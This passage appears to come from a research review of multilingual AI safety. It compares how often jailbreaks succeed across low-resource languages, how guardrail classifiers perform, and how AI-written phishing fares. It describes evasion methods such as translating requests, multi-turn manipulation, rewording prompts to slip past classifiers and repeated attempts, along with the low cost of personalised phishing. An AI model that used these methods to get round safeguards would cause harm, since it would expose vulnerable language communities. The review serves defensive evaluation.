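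Marx and Dunaiski also tested multi-turn attacks, in which a person spreads a harmful goal over several messages. Of 537 English conversations that had succeeded as jailbreaks, 55 passed their translation filter. They sent the translated messages automatically to all seven models. Native speakers then corrected the opening message and carried on the conversation with three of the models, adapting to the replies. The table gives the share of conversations that produced harmful content.

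| Language | Automated, seven models | Native speakers, three models | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 13 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12 |

The overall average rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. The 75.8% figure seems to give more weight to languages with more conversations, since a simple average of the five human rates is 72.1%.

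English had the highest rate in the automated test and was within two points of Afrikaans in the human one. This is partly because the researchers chose conversations that had all worked in English before, which favored English. A long manipulation also requires the model to understand what the person is implying, and the models gave more irrelevant or nonsensical answers in isiZulu and isiXhosa.

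In other tests with elaborate jailbreaks, the effect of translation varied by model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) placed harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts and found that the open model Olmo's failure rate rose from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation, but Llama failed most often in English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused fewer plain harmful requests outside English, but refused more adversarial prompts in several languages than it did in English. Using a low-resource language may therefore help simple harmful requests get past safeguards more than it helps elaborate jailbreaks.

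Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University found that safeguards can be weakest in English, even for single requests. They tested 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every MultiJail prompt ten times in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million answers in total. GPT-5.2 judged between 2.3% and 28.1% of the answers harmful, depending on the configuration.

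A harmful answer in Swahili could be due to a careless model, a difficult request, the language itself or a bad translation of that one prompt. To separate these causes, the researchers borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the models are the students and the harmful requests are the questions. The formula gives the probability that a model handles a request safely:

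P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The terms are as follows:

- θ (theta) is how safe the model is in general.
- δ (delta) is how much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English.
- β (beta) is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ (gamma) is how much harder the language makes requests overall, for all models.
- τ (tau) is how much harder this particular request is in this language than the other terms predict.
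- α (alpha) is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. An input of 0 gives 50%.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. For a hypothetical model with θ = 1 and a request with β = 0 and α = 2, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(2 × 1), or 88%. If δ is −0.2 and γ is 0.2 in Swahili, and the request has no special problem in that language (τ = 0), the probability is σ(2 × [0.8 − 0.2]), or 77%. If a mistranslation raises τ to 0.6, the probability falls to σ(0), or 50%.

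The method predicted results well even for a language the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. It also showed that some requests were unusually hard in particular languages. After allowing for the overall effect of the language, 44% of the requests tested were harder in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in each of the other seven languages. Requests about physical matters such as theft and weapons were affected more than requests about abstract matters such as discrimination.

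Yet 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude, with none from GPT or Gemini. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Different settings of one model behave much alike, so counting models is more informative, and 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English.

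The researchers repeated the test with XSafety, another multilingual collection of prompts. Again 22 configurations were least safe in English, this time out of 53, but the group now included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The reversal is evidently not specific to MultiJail, though which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok only seemed safer in these languages because it didn't understand the requests. Grok was the only model family in which they saw signs of this problem. They used another model to look for answers that showed a failure to understand the language, and it flagged 2.2%. Correcting for these answers changed the rate of harmful answers by less than a percentage point, and the English rate stayed 6 to 9 points above the rate in every low-resource language. The researchers also read 300 pairs of answers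 from the affected configurations. The models typically gave detailed help in English and a short refusal in the low-resource language.

So Grok's results probably don't come from a failure to understand the requests. Nobody has yet shown the cause. One possibility is that developers balance helpfulness and safety differently, and that a model trained to be very accommodating in English is less accommodating in languages where it had less of that training.

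Some other models comply less often in a low-resource language than in English because they don't understand it well. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared English with Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Aya 101, an open multilingual model, had a harmful-response rate 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, and it scored only 0.28 out of 1 for understanding Yoruba. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed within 7 points of its English rate in both Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

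### Four results for one model

Researchers have tested Llama 3.1 8B often enough to show how much the results depend on the method. The first row of the table comes from Aziz and colleagues' study of refusals, described in the previous section.

| Study | What it measured | English or high-resource languages | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Harmful requests refused | 83.5% (ten languages) | 32.5% (six low-resource languages) |
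| *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* | Harmful requests refused | 97.5% (English) | 69.5% (Turkish) |
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | Unsafe answers | 0% (English) | 9.3% (five languages) |
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | Unsafe answers | English as baseline | 23 points below English (Yoruba) |

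Taken alone, the first row suggests that the model lost most of its safeguards in low-resource languages, while the last suggests that it was safer in Yoruba. Much of the conflict probably arises because the first row measures failures to refuse and the last measures harmful help. A rambling answer in broken Yoruba counts against the model in the first row because it isn't a refusal, but counts in its favour in the last because it isn't harmful. The Yoruba result seems to reflect poor comprehension, as it did for Aya 101.

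Results also depend on which languages a study tests. Zhang and colleagues' ten languages include Chinese, Italian and Korean, and only Bengali, Swahili and Javanese count as low-resource in MultiJail's grouping. Migone's 78 languages are all low-resource. A model could do well on the first set and badly on the second without the two results contradicting each other.

Studies also disagree because most large ones use a language model to decide which answers are harmful, and that model may itself be weak in the language being tested. A group of governments led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and compared automated judges with human experts. The largest gaps between the two were in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Japanese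 has plenty of digital text, so the problem isn't limited to low-resource languages.

Translating the answers first doesn't fully solve this. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that harm labels agreed less often after translation, with only 72.4% agreement for Igbo.

Zhang and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-5.2, more thoroughly than most researchers do. Two human evaluators agreed with it on 93% and 97% of 300 sampled answers, though they relied on Google Translate for several languages, including Swahili and Javanese. Even so, replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the measured harmful rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration from 6.6% to 9.7%, a relative increase of nearly half. Many of the differences between languages are no larger than this three-point change.

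Researchers usually limit the length of an answer in tokens, which can also bias the count. The same text often takes more tokens in a language the model knows less well, so the limit may cut off an answer before the harmful part. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* found that cut-off answers lowered harm scores outside English.

Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a request 5% of the time. A study that averages over many attempts records 5%, but if the attempts are independent, someone who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The average is the better measure for an ordinary user who asks once, and the chance of at least one success for a persistent attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that models were less consistent in low-resource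 languages, more often refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on another. Repeated attempts may therefore help an attacker more in those languages than a comparison of averages suggests.

Harmful-response rates don't measure over-refusal, which matters in the user case. The second model in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* refused harmful requests about equally often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and 13.0% to 23.7% in the eleven other languages.

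Because studies differ so much in method, comparing languages within one study is safer than comparing rates between studies. Even then, a result for one model may not hold for another. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) gave four open models the same prompts in English and five Indian languages, and whether they refused more often in English depended on the model.

The results may also be out of date for the newest models. Marx and Dunaiski published in May 2026 but tested models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested small, fast versions of models. Developers could provide newer data by publishing refusal rates for each language, but few of the system reports in the 2025 survey described any multilingual safety testing.

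### Whether better translation makes an attack more likely to work

Marx and Dunaiski call translation quality the critical factor in whether a jailbreak succeeds in a low-resource language. They report that better translations went with more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that better-translated prompts were slightly more likely to get safe answers, with correlations of about 0.11 to 0.21 for two automatic measures of quality and 0.05 for native speakers' ratings.

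The two sets of figures probably describe different things. Zhang and colleagues compared prompts within a language, asking, for example, whether well-translated Bengali prompts got safer answers than badly translated ones. Marx and Dunaiski don't state what they compared, but they probably compared languages with each other. The average quality scores and success rates they list for their four African languages correlate at 0.87 to 0.94, whereas correlations near 0.9 would be very surprising for individual conversations, each of which either succeeds or fails.

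A correlation across languages would rest on very few data points. Attacks succeeded most often in Afrikaans, which had the best translations, and least often in isiXhosa, which had the worst. But the models probably also work best in Afrikaans and worst in isiXhosa, so the correlation can't show whether attacks failed because the translations were bad or because the models were less capable in the language.

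The experiment with native speakers is weak evidence that bad translation kept success rates low in isiXhosa and isiZulu. Marx and Dunaiski take it as confirmation, because the rates in those languages rose by 12 to 13 points once people had corrected the machine translations. But the rate also rose by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to correct. The speakers had other advantages over the automated test, since they could respond to what the model wrote and faced three models instead of seven. If bad translation had been the main obstacle, isiXhosa and isiZulu should have gained more than English, but they gained slightly less. Only Afrikaans gained more, and it already had the best machine translations.

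Differences between individual speakers were larger than any of these gains. One isiZulu speaker succeeded in 29% of conversations and another in 79%, so skill at steering a conversation may have mattered more than the quality of the isiZulu.

For typical prompts, Zhang and colleagues' result is more convincing because it compares many prompts while keeping the language the same. They estimate that translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ, the term for how much harder a request is in a particular language. But the average τ was 0.58 for prompts that native speakers rated as badly translated, compared with 0.13 for well-translated ones. Serious translation errors were too rare to affect the overall correlation much, though they can distort the result for a single prompt.

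A serious translation error could lower the measured compliance rate by turning a request into nonsense, which leaves the model with nothing harmful to answer, or raise it by removing the word that would have made the model refuse. Marx and Dunaiski were less likely to see either effect because they filtered out about 90% of the conversations, including the worst translations, before testing. Neither team ran the most direct comparison, which would send the same requests to the same models twice, once in machine translation and once in a native speaker's wording.

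## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers across languages

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, a guardrail classifier can still block the prompt or the answer. Many of these classifiers were trained mainly on English examples, and how well they work in other languages varies greatly between products. Newer multilingual classifiers have closed much of the gap between English and other languages on machine-translated tests, but few other tests exist for low-resource languages.

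### How a classifier reaches a decision

A classifier first splits a text into tokens. A language model then turns the tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, ideally whatever their language. The last step multiplies each number *x* by a learned weight *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and applies the logistic function σ to the total:

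score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The service blocks text whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A threatening message in English gets a total of 1, which gives a score of 0.73, so the service blocks it. The same message in isiZulu gets a total of −0.5, which gives a score of 0.38, so it goes through. Other classifiers, such as Llama Guard, are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score.

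Language can cause problems at each step. When words break into many small tokens, as in Amharic, the embedding is less reliable. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) say this is why their classifier does worse in Icelandic, which has many word forms, than in other languages that use the Latin alphabet.

The choice of embedding model can matter even more. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained the same small classifier on embeddings from six models. Its F1 on Tamil text, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, ranged from 0.04 to 0.67.

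A classifier also needs thousands of texts that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. If nearly all of them are in English, its ability to detect a threat in isiZulu depends on the embedding placing that threat near an English one. Uneven data can also teach a classifier a false shortcut. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one in which a non-Latin script alone raises the unsafe score.

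A single threshold may not suit every language, just as one didn't suit the reward model that scored Ukrainian answers too high. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), a study of general text classification, recommends setting a separate threshold for each language when deciding which texts to send to a human reviewer. But the software must first identify the language, which is also less reliable for low-resource languages.

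### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a service checks 10,000 messages in each of two languages, and 100 of them are harmful. These numbers are invented.

| Setting | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flagged messages that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (recall 0.85, false positive rate 1%) | 15 | 99 | 46% |
| isiZulu, same threshold (recall 0.50, false positive rate 1%) | 50 | 99 | 34% |
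| isiZulu, lower threshold (recall 0.85, false positive rate 8%) | 15 | 792 | 10% |

Lowering the threshold catches 35 more harmful messages in isiZulu but also flags 693 more harmless ones. Without a better classifier, the company must give isiZulu speakers either weaker protection or eight times as many false alarms.

Most papers report F1 instead of these counts:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + wrongly flagged)

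F1 depends on the share of harmful messages in the test. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, the English setting scores 170 ÷ (170 + 15 + 1) = 0.91, and isiZulu with the lower threshold scores 170 ÷ (170 + 15 + 8) = 0.88, but on the 10,000 messages they score 0.60 and 0.17. Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful messages than real traffic does, so a small difference in F1 on a test set can hide a large difference in false alarms.

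The trade-off can be even harsher for real classifiers. *SingGuard* (Bai, He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group, compares classifiers on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic and harmless prompts. One of them, Qwen3Guard, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, while its loose mode doesn't (ServiceNow's *AprielGuard*, 2025). The false positive rates below are calculated from the accuracy, precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall that Bai and colleagues list.

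| Classifier | Recall on RTP-LX | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 29% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 35% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 39% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 83% | 29% |
| SingGuard 8B | 86% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian | 93% | 61% |

Switching Qwen3Guard from loose to strict more than doubles its recall but raises its false positive rate about tenfold. On PolyGuardPrompts, another multilingual test, the same switch raises recall from 75% to 87% and the false positive rate from 3% to roughly 8%. Granite Guardian, IBM's classifier, has the highest recall in the table, but it also flags most of the harmless prompts.

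### Translation, broad training and transfer

One way to cover more languages is to translate every message into English and then use an English classifier. The developer has only one classifier to maintain, and English has the most training data. But translation takes time, and it can remove the words that make a message harmful. When Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate local comments into Malay and Tamil for use as training data, their classifier got worse. They suspect that the translations lost the toxicity or missed the context. Translation in the other direction, into English, could hide a threat in the same way.

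Even so, translation did well in the closest thing to a direct comparison. Bansal and Mishra tested their classifier on IndicSafe, a dataset of Indian-language text with safety labels based on local norms. The larger version scored 0.82 on the original text and 0.85 on an English translation. A version of PolyGuard, a stronger classifier that doesn't support most of these languages, scored 0.91 on the translation, so translating first and using PolyGuard worked better than classifying the original text. This might not hold for languages such as Kamba, where translation tools are much worse.

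Another approach is to train one classifier on many languages. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained *PolyGuard* on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million were machine translations of an English dataset, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots. On the researchers' own test, PolyGuard scored 0.87 for detecting harmful prompts, compared with 0.68 for Llama Guard 3. But all 17 are major languages, so these results don't show that the approach works for languages with little text.

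Kumar and colleagues also had three annotators judge each of 50 examples per language. The annotators agreed only moderately about what was harmful, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their majority verdicts on the English originals and the translations matched much better, at 0.94, so translation seldom changed the verdict, at least in these 16 languages. The annotators' disagreement about harm was a larger problem, and it limits how informative any F1 score can be.

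In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model, as a classifier, using about 25,000 examples in each of eleven languages: English and ten Indian languages. On prompts it scored 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 in the Indian languages, a gap of 0.012. On answers the gap was 0.010. No language fell far behind, and the lowest score for prompts was 0.872, in Tamil.

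This result is impressive for translated text, but Bramhecha and colleagues used Google Translate to produce both the training and test data. The classifier may therefore have learned how Google Translate phrases a threat in Tamil, and a Tamil speaker might phrase it quite differently. A small gap in F1 can also matter in practice. In the 200-message test described above, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 3.5% would lower F1 by only about 0.012 but more than triple the false alarms in real traffic.

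IndicGuard's reported false-alarm rate of 0% is unreliable because it probably rests on a single question. Bramhecha and colleagues tested IndicGuard on XSTest, a collection of unsafe questions and harmless ones that sound dangerous. They report an accuracy of 100% on safe prompts, 58.57% on unsafe prompts and 58.67% overall. The overall figure can be that close to the figure for unsafe prompts only if almost every prompt was counted as unsafe. A test with 449 unsafe prompts and one safe prompt reproduces the percentages exactly.

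The IndicGuard team also tested six languages left out of training. F1 on prompts ranged from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali, so some of the training carried over to them.

CREST relies on this kind of transfer almost entirely. Bansal and Mishra started with XLM-R, a language model already trained on unlabelled text in 100 languages. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100, averaged the embeddings for each language, and grouped languages with similar averages, which produced eight groups. They then trained the classifier on only 13 languages, choosing one or two with more data from each group. A language such as Marathi should benefit from the Hindi examples because the two are in the same group.

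The table gives average F1 on six safety tests for English and six of the eleven languages that Bansal and Mishra left out of the safety training.

| Language | Smaller CREST model | Larger CREST model |
|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Javanese | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Marathi | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Thai | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Afrikaans | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Hausa | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Icelandic | 0.79 | 0.83 |

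The larger model stays within 0.04 of its English score in all eleven languages. Another experiment suggests that adding training data in the language being tested would improve scores only slightly. In Assamese, a classifier trained only on Assamese scored 0.85, and one trained only on Hindi scored 0.84. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained classifier did slightly better than the Sindhi-trained one.

These results probably make transfer look easier than it is. Bansal and Mishra machine-translated all the non-English test data, and they acknowledge that even the best systems struggle to translate accurately into low-resource languages. A clumsy translation often keeps English word order and English ideas of harm, which would favour a classifier that learned from translated English. XLM-R was also pre-trained on all 100 languages, an advantage that thousands of other languages don't have.

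### A local classifier in Singapore

Tan and colleagues at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, took the opposite approach to CREST and built LionGuard 2 for one country. People in Singapore often mix English, Chinese and Malay in a single sentence, a style known as Singlish, and use slang that outsiders don't recognise. The government uses LionGuard 2 to screen prompts and answers in its own AI services.

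The classifier is a small network with 0.85 million parameters. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each text into 3,072 numbers, which the network uses to score the text for six kinds of harm. Only the network needs training, which takes about a minute on an ordinary processor. Tan and colleagues trained it on 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. They labelled the texts with three language models, chosen from six because their labels were closest to those of human annotators.

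Local data made the biggest difference. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.45 for public English datasets alone and only 0.82 for the two combined. The final training data contained no purely Chinese, Malay or Tamil examples, so the classifier's ability in those languages comes from the embeddings and from mixed-language sentences.

Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with commercial services and open classifiers. These are the F1 scores on RabakBench, a Singaporean safety test.

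| Classifier | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 0.70 | Not supported |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.47 |

LionGuard 2 leads clearly in Singlish, where its training data is strongest, but Google's service and Llama Guard 4 do better in Tamil. OpenAI's service fails almost completely in Tamil, and it scored below 0.05 on two other Tamil tests in the same paper. This might be partly because the team used a threshold of 0.5. A service that gave all Tamil messages low scores would get a very low F1 even if it ranked harmful messages above harmless ones. A customer who set a lower threshold for Tamil might get much better results, but with more false alarms.

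The comparison also favours LionGuard 2, because its developers matched the other services' harm categories to their own and ignored any that didn't fit. But this doesn't explain the large differences between commercial services in Tamil. A company that chooses a moderation service by its English results could end up with almost no protection in Tamil.

A list of supported languages is only a rough guide to choosing a service. AprielGuard reports that Qwen3Guard supports up to 119 languages and dialects, while *PL-Guard* (2025) lists eight for Llama Guard (English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai). Llama Guard 3 scored 0.88 on another of the Singaporean tests in Tamil, which isn't one of the eight. But Kumar and colleagues found that it flagged only 11.5% of a set of toxic tweets in Thai, a supported language. It also missed most of the toxic comments in two English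 sets, so the kind of content may explain the Thai result more than the language does.

### Separating the language from the test

A classifier's score, like a harmful-response rate, depends on the test as well as the language. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured an F1 of 0.96 for PolyGuard on RTP-LX and 0.44 on XSafety, although both tests are multilingual.

Zhao and colleagues also wrote their own test prompts in 13 language settings without machine translation. PolyGuard caught 67% of the plain harmful prompts, but only 21% after the researchers reworded them, in the same languages, to sound like professional or bureaucratic enquiries. Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell from 34% to 3%. Changing a prompt's style can therefore lower recall by as much as the largest differences between languages. None of the 13 settings involves a low-resource language, so the test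 can't show whether style matters even more in those languages.

Comparisons between languages are much fairer when they use translations of the same prompts. Kumar and colleagues did this with MultiJail, which covers English and nine other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

| Classifier | F1 in English | F1 in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| DuoGuard | 0.89 | 0.42 |
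| Google moderation | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Bansal and Mishra list DuoGuard as supporting 29 languages. It nearly matches PolyGuard in English, but its score falls by more than half in other languages. PolyGuard performs fairly well across the nine languages, even though its safety training didn't cover four of them. An average over nine languages can hide a bad result in one of them.

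This kind of comparison also helps explain the low recall that Bai and colleagues found on RTP-LX. They conclude that several classifiers under-flag harmful prompts in languages other than English, although nearly everything the classifiers do flag is harmful. Their results do show low recall, but they combine all the languages and don't include English for comparison. When Kumar and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on RTP-LX, it scored 0.49 in English and 0.45 in the other languages, so it was missing most of the toxic prompts in English too. OpenAI's service fell from 0.88 to 0.74, which is better evidence of a language gap.

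Vajjala (2025), in *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, tested five small or commercial classifiers on four datasets covering 18 languages. All five were better at detecting harm in some languages than in others. For example, the smaller of two Granite Guardian models flagged an English question about how to cause a train crash but labelled it safe in Bengali, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. The developers seem to have trained all five only on English examples. Granite Guardian still did best across languages, possibly because its underlying language model supports more of them.

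Vajjala tested only the two Granite Guardian models on harmless prompts, so her conclusion that all the models find too much harm in safe prompts may hold only for Granite Guardian. That would explain why it seems to conflict with the finding that classifiers under-flag. In the earlier table, Granite Guardian had a 61% false positive rate, while most of the other classifiers flagged few harmless prompts. Its over-flagging still matters for small languages, because the gap between its accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts was much wider in Swahili, Thai and Hindi.

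Vajjala's strongest criticism is of the test data. Besides the question about credit card fraud, MultiJail oddly counts "Who are the people getting married?" and "What are the duties of a good wife?" as harmful. A classifier loses points for correctly letting these through. One that flagged everything would get a perfect score because the set contains no prompts labelled safe. Vajjala found the best average results on Aya Red-teaming, the only one of the four sets whose prompts did not start out in English. That could mean the classifiers handle natural prompts better than translated ones, or only that this set has fewer mislabelled prompts.

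Changing only the language avoids many of these problems. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) did this in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, testing classifiers that check an AI agent's actions. They found that small classifiers' verdicts changed more often in rarer languages, while the most capable models' verdicts barely changed.

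## How well models write scams and propaganda in low-resource languages

Refusals and classifiers do little against a message that looks harmless, such as a polite reminder about a pension payment. Whether it fools anyone depends partly on how well the model writes the language. In controlled experiments, people have trusted AI-written messages in English. Scammers have used ChatGPT to write to people in Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. But no published experiment seems to have tested AI-written scams or propaganda on speakers of a low-resource language, and in few recent studies do native speakers rate the writing.

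### What a native speaker notices

A model needs less skill to understand a language than to write it well. It only has to recognise enough words to work out what an isiZulu message means, but to write one it has to get every word and ending right. For example, each isiZulu noun belongs to a class, and the verbs and adjectives that go with it take matching prefixes. A reader can still understand a sentence with the wrong prefix but will notice the mistake.

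A grammatical sentence can also sound wrong if its register, or level of formality, doesn't suit the situation. For example, a text from a daughter who has lost her phone would sound wrong if it were as formal as a letter from a bank.

A scam message is also more convincing if it gets local names and institutions right. A retired teacher near Durban, for example, probably gets her pension from South Africa's Government Employees Pension Fund, while a different agency, SASSA, pays state grants to older people. If a message in perfect isiZulu told her that SASSA had stopped her teacher's pension, she would have good reason to doubt it.

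A Russian influence campaign made a mistake of this kind in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an article on the campaign's website that referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans call the alliance the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours. OpenAI's investigators concluded that someone had machine-translated the article from a Slavic language, though not with ChatGPT.

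Translating a text back into English hides many of these faults, so only people who know the language well can judge whether the original sounds natural.

### Ratings by native speakers

*Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) gave native speakers a five-point scale for rating text. A 3 means the text is clear but has some errors or awkward phrasing, a 4 means it is grammatical and only slightly unnatural, and a 5 means it reads like the work of a proficient native speaker. A scammer may not always need a 5, since many real text messages are carelessly written.

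*The Invisible Gap* (2026) has some of the newest ratings. Native speakers scored 72 answers out of 12 points each, with 24 answers in each of three Indian languages. The models wrote in Latin letters, as many Indians do when they type on a phone. GPT-5.5 scored 10.73 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.30, mainly because GPT-5.5's answers sounded more natural and suited the situation better. Kannada answers averaged 7.11 and Telugu answers 6.89. The Kannada average may overstate the models' ability, because they had more trouble producing Kannada at all.

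The raters complained most often about register, describing answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash as too formal for the casual prompts in all three languages. That is a serious fault in a chat between friends, but banks and pension offices write formally, so a model with this weakness might impersonate an institution more convincingly than it could a friend or relative.

Automatic measures missed much of this. An AI judge's scores differed from the native speakers' by an average of about 4 points out of 12, and it gave 10.4 to one answer that a native speaker gave 3.

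*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) found a similar problem in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. AI judges agreed moderately with native speakers about grammar (a correlation of 0.46), but their scores for overall correctness did not correlate with the speakers' scores to a statistically significant degree (0.16). The judges ranked a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, above a much newer 8-billion-parameter model from the Russian company Yandex, while native speakers ranked them the other way round. Quality scores for small languages therefore deserve little trust if they come only from an AI judge.

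These studies allow only a rough grading of languages. The best models of 2026 can write at least some Indian-language text well in Latin letters, while typical output in Kannada and Telugu is passable. The quality of Bashkir text depends heavily on the model, with average scores from native speakers ranging from 1.16 to 3.82. The Bashkir study adapted fairly small models, so the best commercial ones may do better.

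Neither study covers an African language, and the safety tests described earlier offer only indirect evidence. Mistral answered one harmful request in grammatical Swahili, which suggests that models can write at least passable Swahili. Models gave more nonsensical answers in isiZulu and isiXhosa, and GPT-4 mostly failed to give a clear answer in Hmong in 2023, so models seem to write poorly in those three languages. But this evidence comes from older models responding to harmful requests, often in machine translation, so it is a weak guide to how well a current model would write an ordinary text message.

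### Phishing in English, German and Japanese

Phishing messages try to get people to click a link or reveal information by posing as someone trustworthy. The strongest evidence on personalised AI phishing comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues. Their field experiment targeted 7,741 staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's security training.

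About half of the staff had public information online. Language models read web pages about most of these people and wrote each of them a tailored email. A senior researcher wrote tailored emails to another 100, spending seven minutes on each. The remaining staff got a generic email, either a survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a password notice adapted from earlier training.

| Email | Recipients | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
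|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by models | Staff with public information | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | Staff with public information | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | Staff with and without public information | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | Staff with and without public information | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Both generic emails combined | Only staff with public information | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |

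The paper gives the first rate as 10.0% because it divides by the emails sent instead of those delivered.

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the research institutes involved, puts the increase at 2.4 times. Both figures overstate the effect, because most people who got the generic emails had no public information online, a group that clicked less often. The last row of the table gives a fairer comparison, covering only staff with public information, among whom the personalised emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic ones.

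Researching and writing 4,010 emails still cost only about $120, or $0.03 per email, and took about 45 seconds of computing time for each. Open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters did most of this work on the researchers' own hardware, so no AI company could have stopped them by closing an account.

Real attacks could get more clicks, because the university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming. The researchers had arranged for the spam filter to let their emails through, but this probably made little difference, since the university's security systems flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails in the researchers' test.

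Staff with the least public information about them online clicked on 12.7% of the personalised emails, compared with 6.3% for those with the most. The models tended to write vaguer emails when they had more material.

The personalised emails were in English or the local language, which in Braunschweig is German. Czybik and colleagues don't compare click rates between the two. Both languages have plenty of text online, so the experiment shows what small models can do in high-resource languages.

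A study of Japanese has similar limits. In *PhishLLM*, Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui trained versions of two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, on 20 real Japanese phishing emails. The models wrote all 5,570 phishing emails and 3,589 legitimate ones in the final collection. The team had removed duplicates and nonsense, so the collection doesn't show how often the models wrote good Japanese on the first attempt. They tested the emails on phishing detectors, not on people.

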